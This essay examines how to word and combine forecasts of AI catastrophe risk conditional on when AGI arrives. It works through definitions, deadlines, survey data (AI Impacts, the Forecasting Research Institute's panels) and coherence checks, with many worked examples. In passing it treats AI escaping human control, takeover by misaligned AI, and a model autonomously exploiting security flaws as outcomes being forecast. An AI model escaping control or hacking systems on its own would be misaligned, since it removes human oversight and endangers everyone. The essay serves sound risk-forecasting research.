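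A lower threshold for what counts as advanced AI makes arrival more likely and lowers the risk given arrival. The forecaster with 100 futures expects AGI by 2070 in 50 of them, and a catastrophe in 9 of those 50, so her risk given AGI is 18%. Suppose a weaker kind of AI arrives by 2070 in 75 futures, including all of those 50. Her risk given the weaker AI is then at least 9/75, or 12%. It rises to about 15% if the 2 catastrophes she expects in futures without AGI also fall among the 75. Someone who compared her 12% with a colleague's 18% for AGI might wrongly think she was less worried.

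The definitions can also give different dates for the same events. Suppose people can train AI for nearly any job by 2042, but regulation and slow adoption delay the economic transformation until 2046. AGI would then have arrived by 2043 under Open Philanthropy's definition, but not under the Future Fund's.

Metaculus's question about the date of the first general AI system uses the most concrete criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges use text, images and audio to try to tell it from a human. It must also assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions, average 90% on a broad set of exam-style questions with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. These criteria don't test whether the system could seize power, so a forecaster asked about the risk would have to guess whether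 it could. In *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a tiny play-money market on Manifold, traders put the chance that the criteria are too weak at 76%. The market's creator will resolve it based on whether he feels comfortable calling the first system that meets the criteria AGI.

### When a catastrophe counts as AGI

Under an unusual rule in Beckstead and colleagues' definition, AI that causes human extinction or drastically limits humanity's potential automatically counts as AGI. They had a sensible reason, since an AI that killed everyone might never produce the rapid economic growth that would otherwise mark a transformation. But the rule makes whether AGI has arrived depend partly on whether AI has caused a catastrophe, which is the outcome being forecast.

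Suppose AGI arrives by 2070 in 40 of a forecaster's futures, and 5 of those end in catastrophe through loss of control. Her estimate of the risk is 5/40, or 12.5%. In another of her futures, a weaker AI escapes human control and kills everyone before anyone builds AI that can do most jobs. Under the rule, this AI counts as AGI, so that future adds one to both counts, and her estimate becomes 6/41, or 14.6%.

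The Metaculus criteria could have the opposite effect because they date arrival from the first public description of the system. If one of the original 5 catastrophes came from a system nobody had publicly described, a risk question using these criteria would leave that future out, and the answer would be 4/39, or 10.3%.

The Future Fund's rule can even make a forecaster's estimate of the risk higher for early AGI than for late AGI when the forecaster thinks both are equally dangerous. Suppose 8 of the 40 arrivals happen before 2035, with 1 catastrophe, and the other 32 happen later, with 4. The risk is 12.5% in both periods. If the weaker AI kills everyone in 2032, the early risk rises from 1/8 to 2/9, or 22%, while the later risk stays the same.

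Carlsmith avoided this problem by defining AI systems by their abilities. He rejected "transformative AI" as a condition because AI that took power from all of humanity would count as transformative by doing so. The transformation would then be "the result, not the cause" of what he was trying to forecast.

### Has AGI already arrived?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes it has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as a system that works largely on its own and outperforms people at most economically valuable jobs. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials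 that Astra qualifies. The model scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step work.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered no definition. Marcus has his own ten-point definition, and Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that he thinks Astra meets only one or two of the points.

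Exact test scores may not settle such arguments. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% on it with a setup that let the model keep its reasoning between moves, and 62.7% with the standard setup. A question that counted 90% on this benchmark as AGI would therefore have to name the setup. The benchmark's organisers don't regard even a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of the real world, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

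Astra may come closest to Carlsmith's definition. His list of tasks that bring power includes hacking, and OpenAI says Astra can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them largely by itself. His definition also requires AI to outperform the best humans and to plan with an understanding of power, which these results don't establish. The demonstrations Fried describes all took place on a computer, so they provide no evidence about the model Ferrari.

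Anyone who accepts Brockman's view already knows that AGI has arrived by 2070, so their risk given AGI by 2070 is the same as their overall risk, and only the 2025 to 2030 period of Lifland's five arrival periods still applies. Someone with a stricter definition who answers for that period has to imagine a far more capable system arriving within about three years. The first person may well give a lower risk, but the two answers are about different events.

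### How long does the catastrophe have to happen?

One entrant pointed out in the comments that the words "will suffer" in Open Philanthropy's question left the deadline for the catastrophe ambiguous. He doubted that the judges were interested in AGI that arrives by 2070 and goes rogue in 2500, so he planned to count only catastrophes before the end of this century.

A fixed deadline makes late arrival look safer because it leaves fewer years in which a catastrophe would count. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.3% a year once AGI arrives, whatever the arrival date. The total risk n years after arrival is then 1 − 0.997ⁿ.

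| AGI arrives at the start of | Risk by 2100 | Risk within 30 years of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 19% | 8.6% |
| 2050 | 14% | 8.6% |
| 2070 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 2090 | 3% | 8.6% |

If you ask forecasters for the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, AGI arriving in 2030 appears more than twice as dangerous as AGI arriving in 2070, only because it has 70 years to cause one instead of 30. The difference disappears if you ask about a fixed number of years after arrival.

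The size of this distortion depends on how long she expects the danger to last. A colleague who expects a risk of 2% a year for ten years, and none afterwards, would answer about 18% for every date in the table under either deadline. The two forecasters nearly agree about the risk if AGI arrives in 2030, and neither thinks the arrival date matters. But if both use 2100 as the deadline, the first forecaster's answers will make it look as if she thinks it does.

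Metaculus gives a single resolution date, January 2, 2125, for all five arrival periods in its question. If forecasters treat that date as the deadline, AGI that arrives in the middle of 2027 has more than 97 years to cause a catastrophe, while AGI that arrives at the start of 2080 has 45. At a constant risk of 0.3% a year, the total risk would be 25% in the first case and 13% in the second. Some of the decline in Metaculus's figures, from 50% for the late 2020s to 15% for 2060 to 2099, could therefore come from the deadline alone.

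Removing the deadline creates another difficulty, because even a constant risk of 0.3% a year accumulates towards certainty, passing three quarters within 500 years. To give a lower answer, a forecaster has to assume the danger eventually falls, for instance because people learn to control AI reliably. Her answer then depends heavily on when she thinks that will happen.

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions about the world five years after AGI arrives. The forecast for will_aldred's question on extinction was 2% in late 2025. If the risk stayed at 2% every five years, it would reach about 25% after 70 years. But another Metaculus forecast at the time, for AI reducing the human population below 5,000 before 2100, was also 2%. Either forecasters expect nearly all of the danger within a few years of arrival, or the two questions attracted people with different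 views.

A five-year window also misses slow catastrophes. In late 2025, Metaculus forecasters predicted when the last human would die if an AI catastrophe wiped out humanity before 2300. Their median was February 2046, more than 15 years after the site's current median for AGI, and their range extended to 2086.

Most of the other questions in the series assume that AGI doesn't cause extinction. A forecaster who sees a 50% chance that AGI kills everyone would predict people's happiness five years after AGI only for the cases where they survive, so her answer could be cheerful even though she is very worried. The announcement of the series, *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, illustrates this because its author puts "p(doom)", the probability of an AI disaster, at around 60%. At 2% every five years, it would take more than 220 years to reach 60%, so the short window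 probably explains only part of the gap between the two figures. The phrase "p(doom)" also doesn't specify the outcome or the deadline.

### What counts as an AI catastrophe?

The same Open Philanthropy entrants asked what counted as a catastrophe. One of them, David, thought of existential catastrophes as things like near-term extinction and asked whether a future that was merely much worse than it could have been would also count. The organiser replied that it's debatable whether failing to make good use of humanity's "cosmic endowment" (the resources it could one day reach in space) is an existential catastrophe. The organiser said entrants could concentrate on more recognisable disasters, such as extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or dystopia. David also asked whether the question covered control of a single system or of many, and the organiser accepted scenarios in which people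 collectively lose control of an ecosystem of AGIs.

These replies helped entrants choose a subject but left each entrant to define part of the outcome. Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 futures in which AGI arrives by 2070, and 25 of them go badly.

| Result | Through loss of control | Through people misusing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 3 | 1 |
| Survival in permanent collapse or dystopia | 5 | 4 |
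| A tolerable future, far below what was possible | 6 | 6 |

She puts the risk of extinction from loss of control at 3%. Including collapse and dystopia raises the figure to 8%, adding wasted potential raises it to 14%, and adding misuse raises it to 25%. Two entrants with exactly these beliefs could both have followed the organiser's advice, with one reporting 8% and the other 14%.

Even a precise list leaves room for argument. Guy Raveh, commenting on Beckstead and colleagues' announcement, said people would recognise extinction as doom immediately, but a gradual loss of human influence or a seemingly eternal dictatorship would be more ambiguous. He had also seen critics dismiss the conditional probability as nonsense because AGI and the catastrophe were so poorly defined. The critics have a point, but a vague question can still distinguish someone who answers 1% from someone who answers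 80%.

The Future Fund named two dangers, loss of control and concentration of power, but asked only about the first. Samotsvety counted any existential catastrophe that AI causes. Eli Lifland, who ran its survey, thought the difference was not negligible, though he gave most of the weight to takeover by misaligned AI. A question also needs to explain "causes", because forecasters may disagree about whether AI caused a nuclear war that two countries fought over the lead in AI, or an attack with a virus that a terrorist designed with a chatbot's help.

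The causes a question covers can change how much the risk depends on AGI's arrival date, as well as how high the risk is. Suppose the risk of losing control falls from 20% for AGI in 2027 to 10% for AGI in 2045. Will at Forethought estimated the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 20% for both years, assuming humanity avoids takeover. If that outcome counts as an existential catastrophe, the combined risk falls from 36% (20% + 80% × 20%) to 28% (10% + 90% × 20%). Including concentration of power therefore shrinks the drop in risk from a half to less than a quarter.

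### Disasters before AGI

Some questions ask forecasters to assume that no catastrophe happens before advanced AI arrives. Samotsvety asked its members for the chance of transformative AI (TAI) by 2100 "barring pre-TAI catastrophe", and their combined answer was 81%. The FTX Foundation's question about AGI by 2100 had no such clause, and the group answered 73%. If the clause were the only difference, and any such catastrophe ruled out advanced AI this century, the two answers would imply about a 10% chance of an earlier catastrophe (1 − 73/81). But the questions also define the technology differently, which may explain some of the 8-point gap.

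This clause matters less in a question about risk given AGI, because the condition already excludes disasters that prevent AGI. It still matters for disasters that AGI's developers survive. Suppose a forecaster considers 50 futures in which AGI arrives in the 2060s. In 10 of them, AGI follows a nuclear war that left governments too weak to supervise it, and the risk is 30%. In the other 40, the risk is 10%. Her answer is 14% without the clause and 10% with it. The effect is probably largest for distant arrival dates, which leave more time for a war.

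An earlier catastrophe can also lower the answer. If a permanent world dictatorship takes power in 2040 without the help of advanced AI and builds AGI in 2060, humanity has lost its potential before AGI arrives. This future therefore counts as an arrival without an AI catastrophe, unless AI later causes extinction. A clause that excludes earlier existential catastrophes removes such futures.

### Learning a date and imposing one

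A forecaster can read "if AGI arrives by 2030" as learning that AGI arrived by then, or as someone making it arrive by then. On the first reading, she should revise her beliefs about whatever could have caused AGI to arrive by that date, while on the second she should stay as uncertain as before about the facts that would normally determine when it arrives.

Suppose a forecaster thinks advanced AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build and, as in Forethought's example, expects faster progress after it arrives if it is easy to build.

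| | AI is easy to build | AI is hard to build |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2030 | 80% | 20% |
| Risk if AGI arrives by 2030 | 40% | 10% |
| Risk if AGI arrives later | 38% | 8% |

If she learns that AGI arrived by 2030, she becomes 80% confident that it was easy to build, and her risk estimate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. If she learns that it arrived later, she becomes 80% confident that it was hard, and her risk estimate is 0.2 × 38% + 0.8 × 8% = 14%.

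Now suppose someone fixes the date for reasons unrelated to how hard AI is to build. She still thinks easy and hard are equally likely, so she puts the risk at 25% for the early date and 23% for the late one. A government that read her first pair of answers as the effect of delay would expect delay to cut the risk by 20 points, but it would cut it by only 2. The other 18 points come from what she had inferred from the date about how hard AI is to build.

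The error can also run the other way. If AI is most likely to arrive late in futures where a war has set back research and made countries distrust each other, a late arrival date is evidence of such a war. The risk forecasters give on learning the date could then be higher for later dates, even if a peaceful delay would make people safer.

Beckstead and colleagues explained their probabilities as fair betting odds, so they were asking for the risk one would assign after learning that AGI had arrived by a given date. A bet on the risk given AGI by 2070 is called off if AGI doesn't arrive by then. If it does, the bet stands whatever the reason for the arrival, so fair odds have to account for everything we would learn from the arrival. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, the fall in risk of 1 percentage point a year instead represents the effect of another year of safety research,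 so drawing both on one chart would mix two different quantities.

Carlsmith notes that the date also affects how much a forecaster can learn from today's AI. AGI that arrives in 2029 will probably resemble current systems, so experiments on those systems are good evidence about it, but they may be nearly irrelevant to AGI that arrives in 2065. This holds under both readings, because a company that hurried to build AGI by 2029 would also have to start from what exists now.

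Most questions say "given" or "conditional on", which in probability theory means learning. Many readers will not know this, and someone who worries about AI companies racing each other may naturally imagine a company forcing the date. The two wordings below leave less room for that:

- **Learning:** "Suppose you learn that AGI, as defined above, first arrived in 2029 or 2030, and you learn nothing else. How likely is it that humanity loses control of AI and suffers an existential catastrophe within 30 years of that arrival?"
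- **Imposing:** "Suppose that in 2027 the United States and China agree to limit the computing power used to train AI, and that this makes AGI arrive ten years later than it otherwise would. Everything before the agreement happens as you now expect. How likely is it that humanity loses control of AI and suffers an existential catastrophe within 30 years of AGI's arrival?"

The second wording names a policy because the method of delay affects the risk. If chipmakers kept producing chips during the agreement, companies could train much larger systems as soon as it ended, and progress might be abrupt. Stopping only American companies might let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. The forecaster also has to answer the same question without the agreement to measure its effect. She should not fix a single arrival date in either version, because a government can't choose one. She has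 to consider, for example, both the case where AGI would otherwise have arrived in 2030 and the agreement moves it to 2040, and the case where the agreement moves it from 2050 to 2060.

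## What can be recovered from surveys that ask about dates and risk separately?

The largest surveys on advanced AI use neither of these wordings. Their organisers usually ask separately when advanced AI will arrive and how likely a catastrophe is. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers this way since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute did much the same in its 2022 persuasion tournament, though a follow-up survey and the institute's current expert panel come closer to using a conditional question.

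### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveys people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest survey. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives a response rate of 10% from 19,874 invitations. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less at these conferences than they used to.

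The main question about dates concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some respondents give the year by which HLMI has a fixed probability of existing, such as 50%, and others give the probability that it will exist within a fixed number of years. Someone with settled beliefs about when HLMI will arrive would give matching answers to both versions, but the fixed-years version has tended to produce later dates.

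A much bigger gap appears when AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to take over every occupation.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that every occupation can be automated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Machines that can do every task can also do every task in every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps the word "occupations" makes people think of individual jobs, such as surgeon or plumber, and what might delay the automation of each. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions, but the resulting arrival distribution describes neither group of respondents.

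AI Impacts also varies its questions about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, includes three versions, and each respondent saw one. All three are about something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause in the question | Deadline | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% |
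| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 10% |
| Future AI advances | Within the next 100 years | 5% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second answer should be no higher than the first, yet its median is twice as high. Naming a specific danger may make it easier to imagine. The 100-year deadline did not change the median. Respondents may expect nearly all the danger within a century, or may have paid little attention to the deadline.

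People tend to give round numbers, so small changes in their answers can move these medians a lot. Between 2023 and 2024, the median for the first version rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions in 2024, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. If a few dozen of them had answered 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%.

AI Impacts varied the wording within one survey, so the wording very probably caused the differences. Comparisons between surveys are harder to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a version of the first question that included a note about "unimpeded" AI progress. The median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range. The added note may have raised the answers, but the people who chose to attend were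 probably more worried to begin with.

None of the three versions mentions when HLMI arrives. In a fourth question, which is closer to a conditional one, AI Impacts asks respondents to suppose that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst. The probability of the worst outcome is roughly the risk given arrival at any date, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a median of 5% for it in 2023. This probability averages over every possible arrival date, as it would if the question had a fixed cutoff infinitely far away.

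### Dividing the risk by the probability of arrival

If a catastrophe by year h can happen only after AGI arrives, then

P(D by h | T ≤ h) = P(D by h) / P(T ≤ h).

Dividing the risk by the chance that advanced AI arrives by the same date gives an average conditional risk. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median risk by 2123 was 5%. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, so its chance by 2123 must be between 50% and 100%, and the conditional risk between 5% and 10%. If the survey's occupations question is used for arrival, the chance doesn't reach 50% until 2116, and the conditional risk is just under 10%. Both dates assume that science continues without major disruption. Allowing for disruption would make arrival less likely and the conditional risk a little higher.

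The persuasion tournament asked more detailed questions. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by each of those years that AGI exists. The next table uses the medians that Hadshar reports for both questions.

| By | Superforecasters: extinction | AGI | Extinction ÷ AGI | AI experts: extinction | AGI | Extinction ÷ AGI |
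|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 20.5% | 0.15% | 1.1% | 46% | 2.4% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 74.8% | 0.5% | 3% | 87% | 3.4% |

The conditional risk rises with the horizon for both groups. A later horizon gives AGI that has already arrived more time to cause a catastrophe, so the rise doesn't show that either group thinks late AGI is more dangerous than early AGI. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10% chance of causing extinction whenever it arrives, and that extinction would come exactly ten years later. She gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2040, 20% by 2050, 65% by 2090 and 75% by 2100. Her risk of extinction by 2050 is 10% × 10%, or 1%, and dividing by the 20% chance that AGI arrives by then gives a conditional risk of 5%. For 2100, the same steps give 6.5% / 75%, or about 8.7%. The conditional risk rises by more than two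 thirds, although she thinks the arrival date makes no difference to the danger.

Dividing the median risk by the median chance of AGI adds a further error. Suppose three people put the risk at 1%, 2% and 10%, and the chance of AGI at 10%, 50% and 100% respectively. Their conditional risks are 10%, 4% and 10%, with a median of 10%, but dividing the medians (2% by 50%) gives only 4%. In the tournament, the two medians also came from different sets of people, because 88 superforecasters answered the extinction question but only about 30 answered the AGI question. Just five AI experts answered the AGI question. An organiser with the individual answers should do the division for each person before taking a median.

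### The tournament's follow-up survey

The tournament had no questions about risk given AGI, but the follow-up survey asked for the probability of AGI by 2070 and the risk of extinction if it arrives by then. We can combine these answers with the tournament's estimates of overall risk to estimate the risk if AGI arrives after 2070 or never.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
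| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Risk by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Implied risk by 2100, given later AGI or none | 0.11% | 1% |

The experts give a 20% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 6% risk of catastrophe if it arrives by then, which together account for 1.2 percentage points of their 2% overall risk. The other 0.8 points come from the 80% of futures without AGI by 2070, so the implied risk in those futures is 1%. The first row includes only tournament forecasters who also answered the follow-up survey, so it differs slightly from the tournament's published medians.

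This compares futures with AGI by 2070 to futures without it, which the division couldn't do. Superforecasters' answers imply that extinction is about nine times as likely in the first group, and experts' answers imply about six times. But part of the difference arises because the second group includes futures where AGI never arrives and futures where it arrives after 2070, with less than 30 years to cause extinction by the deadline.

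The contrast also depends on how advanced AI is defined. The survey repeated the question for transformative AI, defined by a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Hadshar reports that the experts' median probability of this by 2070 was 15%, and that they put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 3% if it happens. The implied risk if it doesn't happen by 2070 is (2% − 0.45%) / 85%, or about 1.8%. Under this definition, the experts seem to think that early arrival is 1.6 times as dangerous, instead of six times.

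A more basic problem is that the follow-up question asked for the probability of "human extinction" without naming AI as the cause. Hadshar treats the answers as estimates of extinction from AI, and many respondents may have read the question that way. But in the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 was also 1%. If they took the follow-up question literally, their answers would suggest they thought AGI by 2070 hardly changes the risk of extinction.

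### LEAP's two-step date question

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. In April and May 2026, it asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked in what year this would happen, supposing that it does.

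The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

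The two steps deal with the problem of "never", since nobody has to name a year for something they think won't happen. But the headline date of 2050 leaves out the other 20% of the probability. Multiplying the experts' medians gives rough overall probabilities:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The overall probability therefore reaches 50% around 2057 or 2058. This is the date to compare with AI Impacts' 2042, because the AI Impacts date doesn't assume that HLMI arrives. The gap between the two surveys is then about 15 years instead of 8, even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work. The LEAP date may be slightly late, since experts could take several years to agree that a system already in use is AGI.

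### LEAP's catastrophe question

The next survey, in May and June 2026, asked about a catastrophe that AI causes directly and that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. LEAP's forecasters answered for slow progress by 2030, which leaves AI as a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, which makes it at least as good as the best people at mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for experts:

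| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Of all the answers in these surveys, this one is closest to a risk given an arrival date. AI that fits the rapid scenario would probably count as AGI under most definitions, so the 10% is roughly the risk by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2030. The 2% covers futures in which AGI arrives later or never.

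We can roughly separate the cases where AGI arrives later from those where it never arrives. If AGI still has about an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 after slow progress, and a catastrophe requires AGI, the risk given later arrival is 2% / 0.8, or 2.5%. That is a quarter of the 10% risk after rapid progress. The 2100 cutoff explains some of the difference, because AGI in 2050 would have 50 years to cause a catastrophe instead of 70. If the danger built up evenly over time, this would reduce the 10% to about 7%. The remaining drop to 2.5% suggests that experts see AGI by 2030 as more dangerous. But a large part of the 2% could come from people misusing weaker AI, and then the risk from late AGI would be even lower.

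Both optimists and pessimists among the experts wrote that fast progress raises the risk because governments and society have less time to adapt. That is a claim about the effect of speed, so at least some of the difference would probably remain if someone deliberately slowed AI down, though the medians don't show how much.

An earlier LEAP result does not give the probabilities needed to combine the two scenarios into one overall risk. In that survey, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario had come closest to what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute initially reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress and corrected the wording after critics objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

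The difference matters because two forecasters can both expect an average of 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, yet differ on the overall risk. The first is certain that exactly 23% will choose it, because AI will clearly have progressed slowly but some panelists always exaggerate. The second thinks there is a 23% chance that AI progresses rapidly and everyone chooses the rapid scenario, and a 77% chance that everyone chooses the slow one. With the risks in the table, the first forecaster's overall risk by 2100 is 2%, and the second's is 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or about 3.8%.

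### People who expect AGI early and AGI that arrives early

In the tournament, AI experts expected AGI earlier than superforecasters did and gave higher estimates of extinction risk. Researchers can check whether the same pattern holds among individual respondents. If those who expect AGI sooner also give higher risks, that doesn't show that they think early arrival makes AGI more dangerous, since they might think it makes AGI safer.

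The table shows three made-up respondents who are all sure that AGI will arrive eventually. The survey collects only the dates and overall risks in the second and third columns.

| Respondent | Median arrival date | Overall risk | Chance of AGI by 2040 | Risk if AGI arrives by 2040 | Risk if it arrives later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2032 | 30% | 80% | 28% | 38% |
| Ben | 2040 | 20% | 50% | 15% | 25% |
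| Chloe | 2055 | 10% | 20% | 2% | 12% |

Across the three respondents, the correlation between date and overall risk is −0.98, and a fitted straight line shows risk falling by about 8 percentage points for each decade of later arrival. Yet all three think AGI would be 10 percentage points more dangerous if it arrived after 2040 than before, perhaps because they expect rivalry between great powers to get worse.

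The correlation compares people who differ in more than the arrival dates they expect. Ana may think that AI systems improve quickly and are hard to control, which would give her both an early date and a high risk. Chloe may be sceptical of dramatic claims about AI in general. We can't tell from their overall risks what Ana would say if she learned that AGI won't arrive until 2060. She would say 38%, higher than her current answer and far above Chloe's.

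Earlier AGI dates can also correlate with higher risk estimates when respondents agree completely about the danger. Suppose two people both think AGI has a 20% chance of causing extinction by 2100 if it arrives before then. One thinks there is a 90% chance it will arrive by 2100, and the other thinks there is a 30% chance. Their estimates of the risk of extinction from AGI by 2100 are then 18% and 6%, so the person who expects AGI sooner looks three times as worried.

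Changes from one survey to the next have the same weakness. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the date for HLMI moved 12 years closer, while the median for the general extinction question stayed at 5%. Between 2023 and 2024, the date moved another five years closer and the median doubled. Each later survey had different respondents, who had seen more of what AI could do, so we can't infer from either change how any researcher's risk estimate depends on the date.

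### Adding one question

AI Impacts already asks respondents to suppose that HLMI will exist. It could ask a randomly chosen half to suppose that HLMI first exists before 2040, and the other half to suppose that it first exists between 2040 and 2070. Because assignment is random, the two halves would contain similar mixtures of people, and the difference between their average answers would estimate how much the risk changes with the date for the average respondent. With about 1,500 respondents and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points in their answers, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. The result wouldn't show how many respondents expect late arrival to be safer, because a rise for some people could cancel out a fall for others.

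The tournament's follow-up survey included a question about extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070. A second version, given AGI that first arrives between 2070 and 2100, would have allowed a comparison that excluded cases where AGI never arrives and left at least 100 years for a catastrophe either way. The same people would have answered both versions, so the organisers could have calculated the difference for each person.

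LEAP's forecasters have already estimated the risk of catastrophe by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly by 2030. The institute could keep the same description of rapid progress, say that AI first matches it in 2040, and ask for the risk by 2060. Each forecaster would then have estimated the 20-year risk from roughly the same technology for two arrival dates a decade apart. The institute has also asked the forecasters when they expect the rapid scenario to happen, so it could compare how much the estimates change among those who expect it soon and among those who don't.

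## How can the answers be checked for coherence and scored?

Each extra question about an arrival date is another place where a forecaster's answers may contradict each other. Organisers can check for contradictions as soon as the answers come in, but they may have to wait a century to find out who was right.

### Tests for one person's answers

Some tests use only the arrival probabilities. The chance of AGI by 2043 can't be lower than the chance of AGI by 2030, and the probabilities of separate periods, including "never", must add up to 100%. Another test, which Lifland used, multiplies each period's probability by the risk if AGI arrives then, and compares the sum with the overall risk.

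For cutoff questions where the catastrophe has no deadline, the product

P(D | T ≤ c) × P(T ≤ c)

can't fall as the cutoff c moves later. It is the joint probability that AGI arrives by c and a catastrophe follows at some point. Every future that fits this description for 2030 also fits it for 2043. The test works equally well if all the questions give the catastrophe the same deadline, but it can fail if the question with the later cutoff allows less time.

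Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2043. She puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 40% given AGI by 2030 and at 15% given AGI by 2043.

- by 2030: 40% × 30% = 12%
- by 2043: 15% × 60% = 9%

Arrivals between 2030 and 2043 would have to contribute −3 points. They have 30% of the probability, so their risk would be −10%.

She can think later AGI is safer, but her answer for 2043 also covers the early arrivals. Those contribute 12 points by themselves, so the answer has to be at least 12/60, or 20%, even if AGI that arrives after 2030 is harmless. Alternatively, she could keep the 15% and either lower the risk given AGI by 2030 to 30%, cut the chance of AGI by 2030 to 22.5%, or raise the chance of AGI by 2043 to 80%. The test can't show which number is wrong. She may have read "by 2043" as "around 2043", in which case none of her beliefs need to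 change.

Answers can pass every test and still make little sense. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, a 2026 company study of AI forecasting programs, gives the hypothetical example of a program that puts the chance of Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine at 8% and the chance of it invading Austria at 7%. These numbers break no rule, but they imply an implausible 88% chance that if Russia invades another European country, it invades Austria. Our forecaster would pass the test if she raised her 15% to 20.5%, but she would then be claiming a 40% risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2030 and a 1% risk if it arrives in the 13 years after that. An organiser should therefore show her the implied risk for each period, even when her answers are consistent.

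### Coherent people, incoherent groups

A group's average answers can fail these tests although every member passes. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2070 and a 50% risk of catastrophe if it does, while another gives 10% and 5%. Their joint probabilities are 40% and 0.5%. There are two ways to calculate the group's conditional risk:

- mean conditional risk: (50% + 5%) / 2 = 27.5%
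- mean joint probability / mean arrival probability: 20.25% / 45% = 45%

The second method gives more weight to the forecaster who expects AGI. She accounts for 80 of the 90 percentage points of arrival probability, so her 50% estimate gets eight ninths of the weight.

The 27.5% weights each person's opinion about the danger equally. It suits comparing two groups, or one group's views before and after a debate. A funder who wants an overall risk, and thinks the two forecasters are equally likely to be right, needs the 45%. Multiplying the mean arrival probability by 27.5% would give an overall risk of 12.4% instead of 20.25%. The 45% also suits planning for a world where AGI has arrived by 2070, because its arrival would be evidence for the first forecaster's view. But that use assumes that whoever is right about the date is also a better guide to the danger, which the funder may doubt.

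Averaging can even produce the failed test above from two people who pass it.

| | AGI by 2030 | Risk if so | Joint | AGI by 2043 | Risk if so | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
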